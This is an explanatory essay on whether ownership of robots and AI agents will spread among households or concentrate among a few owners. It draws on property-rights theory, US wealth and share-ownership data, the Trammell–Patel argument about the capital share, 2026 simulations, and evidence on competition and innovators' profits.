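# Will ownership of robots and AI agents spread or concentrate?

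## What it means to own a productive machine, and who owns capital now

A capital good is a lasting thing that people use to produce other goods or services, such as a tractor, a loom or a server. Until recently, nearly every capital good needed people to work it, and its owner had to share the proceeds with them. General-purpose robots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) need far less human help. Economists and policy researchers disagree about whether many households will own them, as happened with cars and personal computers, or whether ownership will be limited to a small number of firms and families, much as a few companies own the large data centres from which others rent computing power.

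Autonomous productive capital means capital goods, physical or digital, that produce with little or no human labour. One example is a robot that unloads lorries at a warehouse all night and needs a technician once a month. Another is an AI agent that keeps a bakery chain's accounts, matching invoices to payments, preparing the tax return and referring odd cases to the manager. The agent is a digital capital good, made up of a trained model and the computers that run it.

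Such machines can exist long before full automation. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, defines full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work then, and might even earn high wages, but nobody would need their labour to make the things people value.

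Use of a machine and ownership of it can spread at different speeds. Millions of people fly, while airlines and leasing companies own the aircraft. Wide use of robots would therefore do little to determine who collects the profits. Mathew Lawrence wrote in *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, that "whoever owns the robots will own an increasing share of national wealth". Lawrence also distinguished between the benefit and the control that an owner gets, which do not always go to the same person.

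### The rights that make up ownership

Lawyers commonly treat ownership as a bundle of rights that an owner can split up. In 1961, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed eleven elements of ownership. For a productive machine, the five most important are the rights to use it, take the income from it, change it, keep others from using it, and sell it.

A café that leases a kitchen robot can use it and keep the income from its cooking until the lease ends. The leasing company keeps the right to sell the robot and usually forbids the café to alter it. If the leasing company borrowed to buy the robot, its bank may be able to seize it when the company misses a payment. Three parties then hold different rights to the robot, so knowing who is listed as its owner isn't enough to know who controls it or profits from it.

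No contract can cover every situation, so economists attach great importance to residual control, the right to decide how an asset is used where no contract or law determines it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as this right in a 1986 paper that used a bargaining argument to explain why firms buy their suppliers.

Suppose an apple grower rents a picking robot for one season. Re-spacing the trees to suit that robot would cost the grower $3,000 and yield an extra $5,000 of fruit the next year. The new spacing is worthless without the robot, and the lease does not cover next year. The robot's owner can refuse to renew it, so the two bargain over the extra $5,000. If they split it evenly, the grower gets $2,500 and has lost $500 on the work. A grower who expects this will not re-space the trees, and the net gain of $2,000 is never made. A grower who owned the robot would re-space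 them, because he or she would keep the whole $5,000.

The same reasoning can favour ownership by the robot's maker. If the maker could add more value by improving the robot than the grower could by moving trees, it may be better for the maker to own it, since the maker would otherwise hold back on improvements for fear of the grower's bargaining power. So the theory doesn't imply that users should generally own their machines.

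Hart and John Moore extended the argument in 1990 to the people who work with an asset. Its owner can shut them out, and so has power over anyone whose work is worth more with the asset. Much of their analysis concerns workers' incentives to invest in their own skills. Those incentives would matter less with machines that need few workers, but the power to exclude would be just as important because people would still want access to what the machines make.

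### Machine, software and shares

The person who held the title to an old tractor owned nearly everything valuable about it, but a robot or an AI agent has at least three separate layers of property.

- **The machine.** For a robot this is the body, with its motors, sensors and battery. For an AI agent it is the chips and the building that houses them.
- **The software.** This includes the trained model that turns camera images or written requests into actions. A buyer usually gets a licence to run it, and the developer keeps the copyright and often the power to update it.
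- **The shares.** A firm may hold the machine, the software or both, and the firm's shareholders own the firm. They have a claim on its profits and, as a rule, a vote on who sits on its board. They have no right to walk in and take a robot home.

A household could own a robot outright but license the software that runs it and hold no shares in the company that wrote that software. A household without a robot could still collect dividends, through a pension fund, from companies that own a million of them.

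### One hundred robots, three arrangements

Imagine 100 households and 100 identical robots, each of which earns $10,000 a year after costs. In the first arrangement, every household owns one robot. In the second, a firm owns all 100 robots, every household holds 1% of its shares, and the firm pays out all its profit. In the third, one household holds 50.5% of the same firm's shares, and the other 99 hold 0.5% each.

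| Arrangement | Yearly robot income | Who directs the robots | What a household can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot per household | $10,000 each | Each household directs its own | Its robot |
| Firm with equal shares | $10,000 each | Managers, under a board that all 100 households elect | A 1% stake |
| Firm with one large holder | $505,000 for one household, $5,000 for each of the others | Managers, under a board that the large holder can elect alone | A controlling stake for one household, a 0.5% stake for each of the others |

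The first two arrangements give a household the same income but different degrees of control. A household with its own robot can lend it to a neighbour, put it to a new use or switch it off. A household with 1% of the firm has one vote in a hundred and must accept the outcome. Owning a share does provide some insurance. If five robots break down for a year, five households in the first arrangement lose their whole robot income, while each shareholder in the second loses $500.

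In the third arrangement, control is more concentrated than income. The large holder takes about half the profit and, under ordinary majority voting, makes every decision open to shareholders, including whether to pay a dividend. Company law gives small shareholders some protection against abuse, but many firms issue a class of shares with extra votes, which lets a founder keep control with much less than half of the money at stake.

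### How ownership turns into income inequality

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a group divides something, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). To calculate it for income, statisticians rank people from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The plot is a straight diagonal line if everyone has the same income, and a curve that sags below that line if they don't. The coefficient is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. Robot income has a Gini coefficient of 0 in the first two arrangements and about 0.50 in the third. If the large holder had 90.1% of the shares and the others had 0.1% each, the coefficient would be 0.89.

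The effect on inequality in total income depends on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of to workers. If every household in the third arrangement also earns $40,000 in wages, robots bring in $1 million of a total income of $5 million. The capital share is then 20%, and the Gini coefficient for total income is only 0.10. If the robots' earnings rise until the capital share is 80%, with shareholdings unchanged, the coefficient rises to 0.40. Trammell points out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which hardly affects income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the nation's income.

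According to Trammell, capital's share of income in developed countries has historically ranged between 20% and 40%, though it has recently reached as much as 44% in American business outside farming. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes if accumulating capital raises this share, and gross complements if doing so lowers it. Hammers and hands are complements: a third hammer is little use to a person with two hands, so a glut of hammers lowers the return on each one and makes hands more valuable. Whether robots will also complement labour is one of the main disputes between those who expect ownership to concentrate income and those who do not.

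Ownership may also affect how much there is to share. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which households own part of the extra profit that automation creates. Their return on savings is R = r + θΠ/K, where r is the ordinary return on productive capital, Π the extra profit, θ the fraction of it that domestic households own, and K the capital stock. A low-skilled household with savings can then lose wages to automation and recover part of the loss as an owner. In the long run, automation lowers household consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership and raises it in one with broader ownership. The scenarios also differ in productivity, job exposure and how quickly equipment becomes obsolete, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of ownership. A rough comparison with American data places the present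 economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

### Who holds wealth and shares now

Wealth is far more concentrated than income. Trammell gives the United States a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimates that a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The wealth figure is uncertain, and a UBS report that the bank has since taken offline put it at 0.83. Both wealth figures are higher than the highest income coefficient on record for any country, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. The United States is more unequal than other developed countries, but Trammell, following the French economist Thomas Piketty, finds wealth more concentrated than income in every time and place with records.

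The top 1% of American households now hold 32.5% of household wealth, their highest share since the Federal Reserve's data series began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top 1%'s share was 22.5% in 1990, according to CT Mirror (2026), which counts about 1.4 million households in the group, each with at least $12 million. The wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

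Rising share prices explain most of the recent increase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Income inequality, however, seems to have narrowed slightly. The Federal Reserve's triennial survey, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), found that median family income rose 7% after inflation while mean income fell 6%.

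Share ownership is the closest available guide to who would own robots and AI agents if firms held them, and it is more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The table compares Trammell's estimate for public stock with the distribution of all household wealth from Wealth in America, a site that republishes Federal Reserve data.

| Households, by wealth | Share of all wealth, third quarter of 2025 | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 |
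|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 31.7% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 29.4% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.5% | 1% |

The stock column gives a Gini coefficient of 0.90 if everyone within each group holds the same amount. Holdings within the top 1% are surely unequal, so the true figure is probably higher.

Official estimates are somewhat less lopsided than Trammell's. For 2023, the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* puts the top 1% at about 49% and the next 40% at about 12%, twice Trammell's figure for the latter group. Unlike Trammell's figures, the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* include shares in privately held corporations as well as public ones. Private companies tend to have fewer and richer owners, so including them should raise the top 1%'s share, yet the official figure is lower. The official series is the safer guide because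 the Federal Reserve publishes its method and code. It divides national balance sheets among groups of households using a survey conducted every three years, and forecasts the division for the quarters since the last survey.

In the second quarter of 2026, the newest available, the top 1% held 50.9% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, worth nearly $33 trillion, and the bottom half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). In an earlier release, for the first quarter, the bottom half held 1.1% and the next 40% held 11.6%, which leaves 87.3% for the top tenth. The bottom half's drop from 1.1% to 0.6% in three months looks more like a revision of the estimates than a wave of selling.

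The share of these assets held by the 40% of households just above the median has fallen over a longer period. It was 21.2% in the summer of 2002. The share of the top 1% has moved less steadily. It was 42.7% in 1989, fell below 40% in 2001, rose to 52.4% in 2019 and fell back below 49% in 2022.

Many more people own some stock than these percentages might suggest. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that 58% of families in the 2022 survey held shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but only 21% held any directly. Houses matter more to poorer households. Trammell estimates that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but a house does not give its owner a claim on the profits of a robot factory.

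Pensions spread claims on capital more widely. The Federal Reserve counts pension entitlements separately from shares. In early 2026, the top 0.1% held 1.6% of entitlements to defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*. The rest of the top 1% held 5.0%. Together they held 6.6%, compared with about half of all equities and fund shares. In defined-contribution plans, where workers build up individual accounts, the top 1% excluding the top 0.1% held 10.6%.

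How much a worker would gain from robot profits depends partly on the kind of pension they have. A defined-benefit plan typically pays according to salary and years of service, so a surge in robot profits would help the fund pay the promised pensions but wouldn't raise them. A worker with an individual account invested in shares would gain directly. Workers with either kind of pension would have little say over the robots, because fund managers and trustees usually vote the shares.

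## The case that ownership will concentrate

A small part of the population has owned most American shares for as long as the Federal Reserve has kept records. But wages still make up most of national income, which limits how far concentrated ownership can skew incomes. In December 2025, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that advanced AI and robotics will remove that limit.

Trammell and Patel's essay starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns, so inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They expect that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything will end up with the people who are richest when machines take over from labour,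 or with their heirs.

### Why more capital has raised wages

Suppose a few families own all the wells in a desert. A family that digs another well earns more but slightly lowers the price the others get for their water. If every family keeps digging until water is abundant, the price collapses, so the families together earn less than they did at the start and the gains go to the people who drink the water.

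Trammell and Patel use this example to describe capital in an economy that still needs workers. Machines without enough people to run them are like surplus hammers, so when owners accumulate capital quickly, they lower their own returns and raise wages.

The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. Economists often assume that σ stays constant as capital accumulates. Output Y then depends on capital K and labour L as follows, where a is the weight of capital in production and p = (σ − 1)/σ:

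Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, the capital share is:

Capital share = aK^p / [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]

The ratio of capital income to labour income is a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^p. When σ is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes and p is positive, so more capital per worker raises the ratio. When σ is below 1, p is negative and more capital per worker lowers the ratio. When σ is 1, capital per worker has no effect on the ratio.

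The table shows an economy in which a third of income initially goes to capital. Capital per worker then rises eightfold, with no change in technology.

| σ | New capital share | Return on a unit of capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 6% of its old level | 2.1 times its old level |
| 1 | 33% | 25% of its old level | 2.0 times its old level |
| 1.5 | 50% | 44% of its old level | 1.8 times its old level |
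| 3 | 67% | 71% of its old level | 1.4 times its old level |

When the number of machines grows eightfold, owners' income falls by about half if σ is 0.6 and rises more than fivefold if σ is 3. Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share need not mean falling pay. This holds only while technology stays fixed, because new technology can also lower pay by shifting tasks from workers to machines.

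### What changes when machines replace workers

A robot that needs nobody to run or repair it keeps its value when workers are scarce. Trammell and Patel therefore expect capital and labour to become gross substitutes, and capital's share of income to climb towards 100%. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes such a case, in which differences in people's skills no longer affect inequality.

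Trammell and Patel's argument depends on consumers' tastes as well as on what machines can do. Some people may always want a human violinist or waiter, but the argument requires only that each job have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't spend a growing share of their money on the human version as the machine version gets cheaper. If they do, labour remains a bottleneck and its share of income could even rise.

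As capital's share of income approaches 100%, income becomes as unequal as ownership. If Americans held all their present wealth in one fund that owned all capital, the country's income Gini coefficient would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the present figure for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure because poorer households hold so much of their wealth in houses. Land itself accounts for little of a typical house's price, since the median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the value comes from an ageing building and from being near other people, which should lose value relative to company shares in an automated economy.

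### How saving widens the gap

Once people live entirely on investment returns, their wealth grows at their saving rate multiplied by their rate of return. Take two families that each have $1 million and earn 30% a year, paid annually. The first saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows 27% a year. The second saves 60%, so its wealth grows 18% a year. The ratio between the two fortunes doubles in a little over nine years. After 30 years, the first family has about $1.3 billion and the second about $143 million.

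Both families are then extremely rich, and a third family that started with nothing still has nothing. In an economy that needed workers, the first family's saving would have raised the third family's wages.

If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with an income Gini coefficient of 0.95. They expect inequality to keep rising instead, because the rich have tended to save a larger share of their income, a pattern that holds all the way up the income scale. Even if today's rich stopped saving more than others, any group of persistent savers would eventually become the new rich.

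Returns are unequal too. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, American university endowments that started out larger earned higher returns, and the largest earned unusually high ones. A large fund can pay for better managers and has access to more kinds of investment. Some of the best investments are young companies that grow quickly by taking customers from old ones, and during that growth their owners are mostly founders, early employees and private investors.

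At present, a person with a good idea and little money can overtake an heir, because investors have to find talented people and give them a stake. If the entrepreneur is an AI, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a copy, and nobody needs to give it a stake. Trammell and Patel expect this source of new fortunes to disappear when entrepreneurs are themselves capital.

Inheritance would matter more for a similar reason. People now save from their wages, and the capital they accumulate raises the next generation's wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Family fortunes have often ended because an heir spent them. In an automated economy they would end only this way, and the family could not earn the money back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to use trusts more often to stop heirs from spending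 quickly.

The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and techniques and employ underused workers more productively. If machines need no workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, as oil already helps the Gulf states attract data centres. But natural resources provide only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of poorer countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

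### Private companies and stock-market listings

The public cannot easily buy into the companies that may gain most. When Trammell and Patel wrote, an American saving for retirement could not directly buy shares in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but the Sultan of Oman could. By their estimate, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. That estimate covers closely held companies outside finance, a much broader group than AI start-ups, so it is only a rough guide to who will own robots and agents.

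They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as software and unpublished research. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that described its technology well enough to reassure them would give some of it away. Large investors can pay to investigate for themselves, so they will pay more for the shares. Extreme inequality would further discourage companies from listing on the stock market. Companies bear the cost of listing to reach more investors, and they would gain little from it if a few people held nearly all the money. AI could have the opposite effect by making companies easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool.

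When a company lists on the stock market, small investors and pension funds can buy a claim on its future profits, but the gains from its earlier growth have already gone to founders, staff and private investors. Founders who keep shares with extra votes can give up most of their claim on profits and still run the company, so listings could spread the income from AI without spreading control.

### Concentration through market power

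Ownership could also concentrate much faster than it would through differences in saving alone. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a possible "AI black hole", in which a handful of AI developers absorb a large part of the world economy. It begins when governments that are worried about China and badly need growth finance the leading developers and exempt them from rules on land, energy and data. Cheap capital and light regulation then let the developers buy companies that supply them or buy from them, and that are worth more inside the group than outside it. Amazon, for example, has bought a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania for $650 million.

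Companies that stay independent may still lose their profits. A firm that has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around an AI model is in the same position as the apple grower who re-spaced the trees to suit a rented robot. The model's developer can raise its price and take much of the gain. It can do this only if the customer has no good alternative, so Carvalho's scenario depends on there being few developers that don't compete hard.

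Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, and thought it became less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, downloadable model in January 2025. If powerful AI is cheap to develop and run, its developers have little power over others. Profits might then go to the companies that sell AI applications, much as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than many of the firms that supplied its equipment. The application companies could grow very large, since they could use AI agents instead of recruiting staff.

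Carvalho also doubts that politics would correct the result. European elites accepted wider voting rights and public services partly because unrest threatened them and their factories, and they supported schools and health care partly because they needed capable workers. AI could weaken both motives. By contrast, Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work.

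### Evidence that capital and labour are complements

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the historical evidence is against Piketty. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among countries with similarly advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also work mainly on saving labour. If 100 workers and 1,000 robots were interchangeable, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would focus on the robots instead.

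Piketty's contrary evidence came from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was scarce relative to output but its share of income dipped. The economist Matthew Rognlie objected that housing distorts the figures. A house provides shelter without anyone working in it, so housing is weak evidence about whether machines need workers. After leaving out housing and correcting for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, Rognlie found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions, as they would if capital and labour were complements.

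Trammell and Patel reply that these results are about machines that needed people. That is a sound answer, but it means their main premise has no historical support and depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. The median estimate for when machines would be able to automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058.

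Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents a thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones, with two cases in which very powerful AI would instead drive the capital share to zero. In the first, capital and labour remain complements, as in the top row of the table. In the second, AI replaces people completely and becomes so abundant that it is free like air. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Dos Capital* that nobody would pay for labour in the second case either, because machines that cost nothing would be perfect substitutes for people.

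### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution would raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%, since it might stop at 70% or 80%. Labour's share would vanish only if people had no comparative advantage in any task or if capital kept growing faster than labour for ever. The second condition requires the return on each new machine to cover depreciation plus a reward to savers for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year.

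Fast progress makes this harder because last year's equipment becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want to earn 3%, a machine must bring in 33% of its price every year. The return has to stay above that level no matter how many machines already exist.

Easy substitution of machines for workers would, by itself, leave returns on capital far below 33%. In the formula for output, when σ (the elasticity of substitution) is above 1, the return falls towards a floor instead of towards zero as capital accumulates. The floor equals the starting return multiplied by the starting capital share raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). If capital gets a third of income and is worth three years of output, the starting return is about 11% before depreciation. The floor is then about 6% if σ is 3, and about 1% if σ is 1.5. For returns to reach 33%, machines would also have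 to produce much more per dollar invested, which may depend on how cheaply machines can make other machines.

The size of the return determines how fast fortunes diverge. If the two families in the earlier example earned 4% after depreciation instead of 30%, the ratio between their fortunes would take about 60 years to double. That would leave much more time for taxes, divorces and bad investments to interrupt the divergence.

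Even so, a capital share of 80% would be far higher than any developed country has recorded, and would make incomes much more unequal if share ownership stayed as it is. Zvi objects that it is pointless to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has done so. That is a fair point about the end state, but Albrecht is more concerned with the decades before it, when most people would still depend on wages.

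### What the 2026 simulations found

Two recent models examine economies in which workers still matter. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates 2,000 households for 600 periods and averages the results of repeated runs. Some households persistently earn better returns than others, and in each period a small fraction die and poorer newcomers replace them. The standard deviation of returns has a large effect on who ends up with the wealth.

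| Spread of returns | Gini coefficient for wealth | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

In Wossnig's model, unequal returns can concentrate wealth heavily even though capital and labour are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6. Concentration eventually levels off in these runs, partly because the model replaces each household that dies with a poor one. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to pass on their fortunes nearly whole, which would weaken this effect.

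A second set of runs adds an AI developer that charges a licence fee well above its costs. Wossnig assumes this extra profit is a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of national output. If the developer is foreign and reinvests the money in local companies, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. If the developer's owners live in the country, the capital stays domestically owned, but the wealth Gini coefficient is higher, at 0.60 instead of 0.54. The top 1% hold about 17% either way, because the model divides the profit among all shareholders according to their holdings.

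The lasting extra profit seems to drive the foreign takeover. In a version of the model without it, foreigners start with 60% of the capital and drop below 5% by about period 170, as domestic savers buy them out. The 70% figure is probably near the upper end, because the model lets foreign owners spend their profit only on local assets. Wossnig notes that they could take some of it home as goods if the model allowed for trade.

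In Bayraktar's model, automation can enrich a country while leaving its poorest workers worse off. In the favourable scenario, total consumption rises 18% and the capital stock 63%. But low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less, because their labour income falls by about a quarter and they own too little capital to make up the loss. In the adverse scenario, total consumption falls by about half. Domestic households own 45% of automation's extra profit in both scenarios, so the difference comes from other assumptions. Retraining is one of the most important. If automation helps low-skilled workers move up instead of holding them back, consumption in the adverse scenario nearly doubles at the same level of automation.

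Both models show that wealth can concentrate, and poor workers can lose, well before full automation. Neither tests the claim that machines will become gross substitutes for labour, since Wossnig assumes they are complements and Bayraktar sets σ at exactly 1.

### Whether unequal wealth matters, and whether property would last

Zvi reports an objection from the economist Tom Holden, who argues that people should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth. An owner who only reinvests a fortune spends none of it on personal consumption, and the investment may fund machines that make goods cheaper for everyone.

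Consumption is less concentrated than wealth. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Hu, 2026) compares the two at the top of the distribution, using surveys from Australia, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Wealth was more concentrated in all four countries, and three of the four differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Hu also shows that standard models cannot produce this pattern if people always consume at least some fixed fraction of their wealth. The richest households therefore probably spend a shrinking fraction of their wealth as it grows. This helps Holden's case, but it also supports the assumption about saving that Trammell and Patel rely on.

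The main reply to Holden is that wealth brings power even when its owners don't spend it on consumption. Rich people can finance campaigns and buy newspapers, and whoever controls the machines can decide who may use them. Zvi would happily live a long and rich life while others owned galaxies, but accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because it leads to power.

Zvi's main criticism is that the argument rests on unstated assumptions. It assumes that humans survive and prosper, remain the main owners of capital, and can invest sensibly in a world of far more capable AIs. It also assumes that governments will respect property claims of any size indefinitely. Zvi agrees that extreme concentration follows if all this holds, but finds the combination implausible. The technology writer Ben Thompson likewise doubts that such powerful AI would stay under human control and under property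 law as people understood it in 2025.

These doubts are strongest for the distant future, when AIs themselves might own capital. They are weaker for the next decade or two, when courts will probably still enforce shareholders' rights and robots will still need some human help. They also give little reason to expect broad ownership, since a collapse of property rights would threaten small shareholders as well as large ones.

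## The case that ownership will spread

People who build humanoid robots, which have roughly human bodies and are meant for general work, often predict that everyone will have one. "I think over time every human will have a humanoid," Brett Adcock, the founder of the robot maker Figure, told the University of Florida. OpenAI's long-term aim is "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that there would be more robots than people, and that "everyone on Earth is going to have one and going to want one".

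Musk also argued that the gains from AI would be broad, because AI companies "will seek as many customers as they possibly can" and their costs fall every year. But customers may use AI and robots without owning them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉Optimus机器人考虑只租不卖，生产力是人类的5倍* (2026), Musk said in November 2026 that Tesla would probably lease its Optimus robot instead of selling it, so "having" a robot could mean renting one.

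Robot makers stand to gain from forecasts of wide ownership, so the case for it needs reasons that don't depend on those forecasts. Some of these reasons come from economists who don't sell robots.

### Competition and falling prices

As a company builds more robots, it spreads its design and tooling costs over more machines and learns to build each one with less waste. Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* relies on high-volume manufacturing to make the company's robots affordable. Musk expects an Optimus to cost about $30,000 to make at first and about $20,000 later. If each doubling of the total number built cut the unit cost by 20%, Tesla's cost would fall to $20,000 once that total had grown to about three and a half times its initial level.

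Buyers benefit from lower costs only if makers compete, because a lone maker can charge whatever a robot is worth to the customer. Makers with close rivals have to cut their prices as costs fall, and more companies are entering the market. *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that global shipments of humanoids rose 272% in the first half of 2026 and that OpenAI has begun hiring engineers to design robot bodies as well as software.

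Competition could be even fiercer among AI developers. The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo point out that a business can often replace one model with another by changing a configuration setting. It isn't tied to one model in the way that people are tied to Facebook because their friends use it. Their paper, *Three theses on AI value capture*, compares the prices of a popular Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Chinese model costs $1.15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, and Claude costs $25. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect cheap alternatives like this to limit what the leading developers can charge.

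*Unit economics vs the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that rivals can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. If the cheaper model does nearly as well, competition pushes the price of AI down towards the cost of running the computers.

Early profits fit this account. Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of about $559 million, or 5% of revenue. But a company that is spending heavily to compete may earn little now and much more later. Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expects AI developers to escape low margins by shifting from selling access to models to selling products built on them. A firm that keeps its records and daily routines inside such a product can't switch to a competitor just by changing a setting.

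Falling prices would spread ownership only if several makers stayed independent and were willing to sell, and if households and small firms could raise the money to buy. The argument would fail if prices stayed far above costs while output multiplied, or if makers only rented out their machines.

Even if ownership spreads, owning a robot may not bring in much, because the competition that lets small owners buy one also reduces what it earns. Suppose a $20,000 robot earns its owner $10,000 a year after running costs and wear. Anyone who can borrow at 5% will want to buy more, and as robots multiply, the price of their work will fall until each one earns about $1,000 a year. A household with one robot then gets cheaper services and $1,000 a year, not enough to replace a wage, while a family with 10,000 robots gets $10 million.

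### How much innovators keep

In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. He measured Schumpeterian profits, the profits from innovation above the normal return for investment and risk. If innovators keep most of the gain from a better technique, their profits rise and prices fall little, but if rivals copy it quickly, prices fall and profits hardly change.

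NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises Nordhaus's method for estimating Schumpeterian profits. These profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the gain the innovator takes in the first year, and how quickly that share shrinks as patents expire and competitors catch up. For American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators took 7% of the gain in the first year and that their share shrank by 20% a year.

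Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year for ever. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while the saving continues. If people discount future money at a rate r, the saving is worth 100/r today and the innovator's profit is worth about 7/(r + 0.2). The innovator's share of the total is then:

Share kept = 0.07 × r/(r + 0.2)

With r at 9%, this comes to 2.2%, which matches Nordhaus's estimate for the whole period.

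Nordhaus applied his figures to the technology boom of the late 1990s. Shares in computing, software and telecommunications companies gained roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. That rise would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created, but at the rates he had estimated, it should have been about $400 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the estimates to major industries and again found that consumers received most of the benefit.

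Later research on AI points the same way. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus (the benefit to users beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the figure to $183 billion for July 2026. By comparison, the main AI companies took in an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025.

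The size of that gap is uncertain. The questions were hypothetical, and half of users would have accepted about $11, so a minority who value chatbots highly account for most of the total. The revenue figure also excludes sales to businesses, and the surplus excludes what those businesses gain.

Nordhaus's result is good evidence that users benefit from innovation, but we can infer little from it about who will own the machines. Cheap goods reached nearly everyone in the period he studied, but a small minority still held most shares at the end of it.

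A more serious problem is that Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits that innovators earn, exclude the normal return on capital. Nordhaus found that these profits added only 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital, while American companies outside finance earned about 5.9% after tax. Trammell and Patel's argument concerns the whole return, so it would hold even if Schumpeterian profits were zero.

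The people in Nordhaus's data also had wages to spend, because firms still needed workers. A price cut is worth much less to someone who has lost their wages and owns no capital. So we can't conclude from his estimate that gains would be widely shared if labour were no longer scarce.

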